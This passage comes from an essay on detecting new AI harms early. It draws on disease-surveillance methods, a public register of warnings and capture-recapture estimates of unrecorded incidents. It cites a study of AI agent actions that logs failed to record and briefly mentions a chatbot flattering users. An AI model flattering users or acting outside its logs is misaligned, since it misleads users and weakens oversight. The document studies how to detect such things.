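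With one false alarm a month, the software found 92% of 100 simulated outbreaks, in an average of 4.97 days. Three alternative methods found 77% to 81% and took more than six days. These results may not carry over to chatbots, because the simulated outbreaks were concentrated in a few places over a short time, while cases of an AI harm might be scattered around the world and build up over months. Analysts could look for concentrations by product, model version or type of user rather than by place.

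Nobles, Lall and colleagues (2022), in *Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats*, developed the method further and ran it on data from the first wave of COVID-19 in New York City. Most of the highest-scoring clusters were made up of COVID patients, but the first cluster that might have been COVID appeared on 17 March, 16 days after the city's first confirmed case. The test started on the day of that case, so it could not have shown a warning before then. The result suggests that the method was slow to distinguish a new illness with common symptoms, such as coughs and fevers.

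A language model used in a replay may recognise "AI psychosis" in posts from 2024 because its training data include later accounts of it, so its result could overstate how well it would detect a harm nobody has named. Researchers could instead use a model whose training data end before the harm became known, but it would probably be less capable. Sheahan found that OpenAI's older models missed more problems than its newer ones, so an older model's result would probably understate what a current model could do.

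Invented harms are a useful check because they cannot appear in a model's training data. If a model detects the real harm much sooner than equally common invented ones, it is probably relying on what it memorized in training. Human analysts have hindsight too, so they should lock their settings before the replay begins. They should also run the method on periods when no new harm emerged, to count its false alarms.

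### A public register of early warnings

A public register of warnings could provide the count of failed predictions needed to judge a warning such as Østergaard's. Each entry would include a date, a description specific enough for a stranger to look for cases, the evidence that would confirm the warning, and an expiry date. People who had not written any of the warnings would judge the results.

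A separate group would list the harms that became salient each year, without looking at the register. Suppose that 40 warnings expired or came true in a year, and six of them correctly described harms on the group's list of 15:

precision = 6 / 40 = 15%

recall = 6 / 15 = 40%

The register would also publish the lead time for each hit. Listing every author's false alarms would discourage people from filing hundreds of guesses. The judges should separately record any problem that a developer fixed because of a warning.

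Some warnings would be dangerous to publish, such as one that explains how to misuse a model. The author could instead publish a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the text. When the author later releases the warning, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text has not changed.

### Estimating how many cases remain unseen

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases are missing from both. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases on the lists and m is the number on both, the estimated total is:

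N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose that one database has 120 incidents of a particular harm, another has 80, and 24 are in both:

N = 120 × 80 / 24 = 400

The second database contains 24 of the first one's 120 incidents, or 20%, so its 80 entries should be about 20% of all incidents, for a total of about 400. The two databases contain 176 separate incidents between them, which leaves an estimated 224 that are in neither.

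This assumes that an incident in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. News-fed databases break that assumption because they draw on the same press coverage. Suppose that 400 incidents occur and journalists cover 100 of them. If each database independently picks up 60 of those 100, about 36 will be in both:

N = 60 × 60 / 36 = 100

The estimate includes only the incidents that reached the press, and misses the other 300.

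Missed matches push the estimate the other way. The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues examined it, and the OECD's monitor held ten times as many entries under a slightly different definition. In the example, an analyst who failed to match half of the 36 shared incidents would get an estimate of 200, which is closer to the truth only because one error partly cancelled the other.

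Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture on AI agents' actions while a separate program kept the true count. Two logs recorded the actions as they happened, and a third record showed the changes that remained at the end. Theodoro repeatedly shut down the services that delivered both logs, so the logs tended to lose the same actions. Theodoro excluded 23 runs for technical problems. Of the remaining 277, the method's 95% interval contained the true count in 269 runs with all three records and in 10 with only the two logs. The two-log estimates were too low by an average of 54 actions, in runs of 316 to 353 actions.

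For AI harms, a list that does not depend on the news would therefore be more useful than a second news-fed database. Insurance claims and calls to poison centres are possible sources. But even a modest dependence between lists can make the estimate unreliable. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs lost actions 20% more often when the third record could not capture them. The interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time, and nothing in the output revealed the problem.

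The method can work with real incident records. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses a more complex version to estimate that existing records miss between 608 and 1,390 fatal incidents. But deaths at sea are a recognised kind of event, and analysts cannot match cases of a harm that nobody has described.

Teams searching for new harms could use the capture-recapture formula to estimate how many kinds they have missed. Theodoro cites earlier work that used it to judge how complete an AI security audit was. Suppose two teams read the same logs separately, one lists 30 kinds of harm, the other lists 24, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is 60 (30 × 24 ÷ 12), of which the teams have found 42. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams would tend to notice the most obvious harms.

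### Objections to open-ended searches

Analysts can search for a harm without knowing its cause or name, but they need some idea of what harm looks like, such as illness, distress or lost money. The software in *Semantic Scan* found illnesses for which it had no category. Analysts cannot find harms that leave no trace in the data this way.

An open-ended search can also produce too many candidates. In a blinded review, New York health officials judged 320 of the 500 highest-scoring clusters from Nobles and colleagues' system meaningful, but only 26 of the top 200 highly relevant. Many of the others were real but of little use to the officials, such as groups of people injured in car accidents.

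Nobles and colleagues then let the officials mark subjects to monitor or ignore, and compared the result with an unchanged version over nine months. The version with feedback showed three clusters similar to ones the officials wanted to ignore, compared with 78 in the unchanged version, and 49 highly relevant clusters, compared with 32. But the officials reviewed up to five clusters a day from each version, or about 1,330 per version, so only around one in 27 was highly relevant even with feedback.

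Ignoring subjects is risky because a new harm may resemble a familiar nuisance. An analyst who ignored complaints about ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 might also have missed some early accounts of delusions. Someone should therefore read a sample of the ignored cases from time to time.

People who receive many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones, a problem called alarm fatigue. A fixed limit on alarms would help. *Semantic Scan* reports that health officials typically consider one false alarm a month acceptable. A strict limit will cause the team to miss some harms, but the team could use planted harms to estimate how many.

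Cost is a more serious objection to investigating alarms than to producing them. Nobles and colleagues expect their system to need 20 to 30 minutes of computing a day, and officials to spend a few minutes reviewing the results. Investigating a promising AI case could take days, since someone may have to contact users, examine logs and consult specialists. Two cases a week, at three working days each, would require more than one full-time investigator. Small developers may not be able to afford this, but several could share a team or send their promising cases to a regulator.
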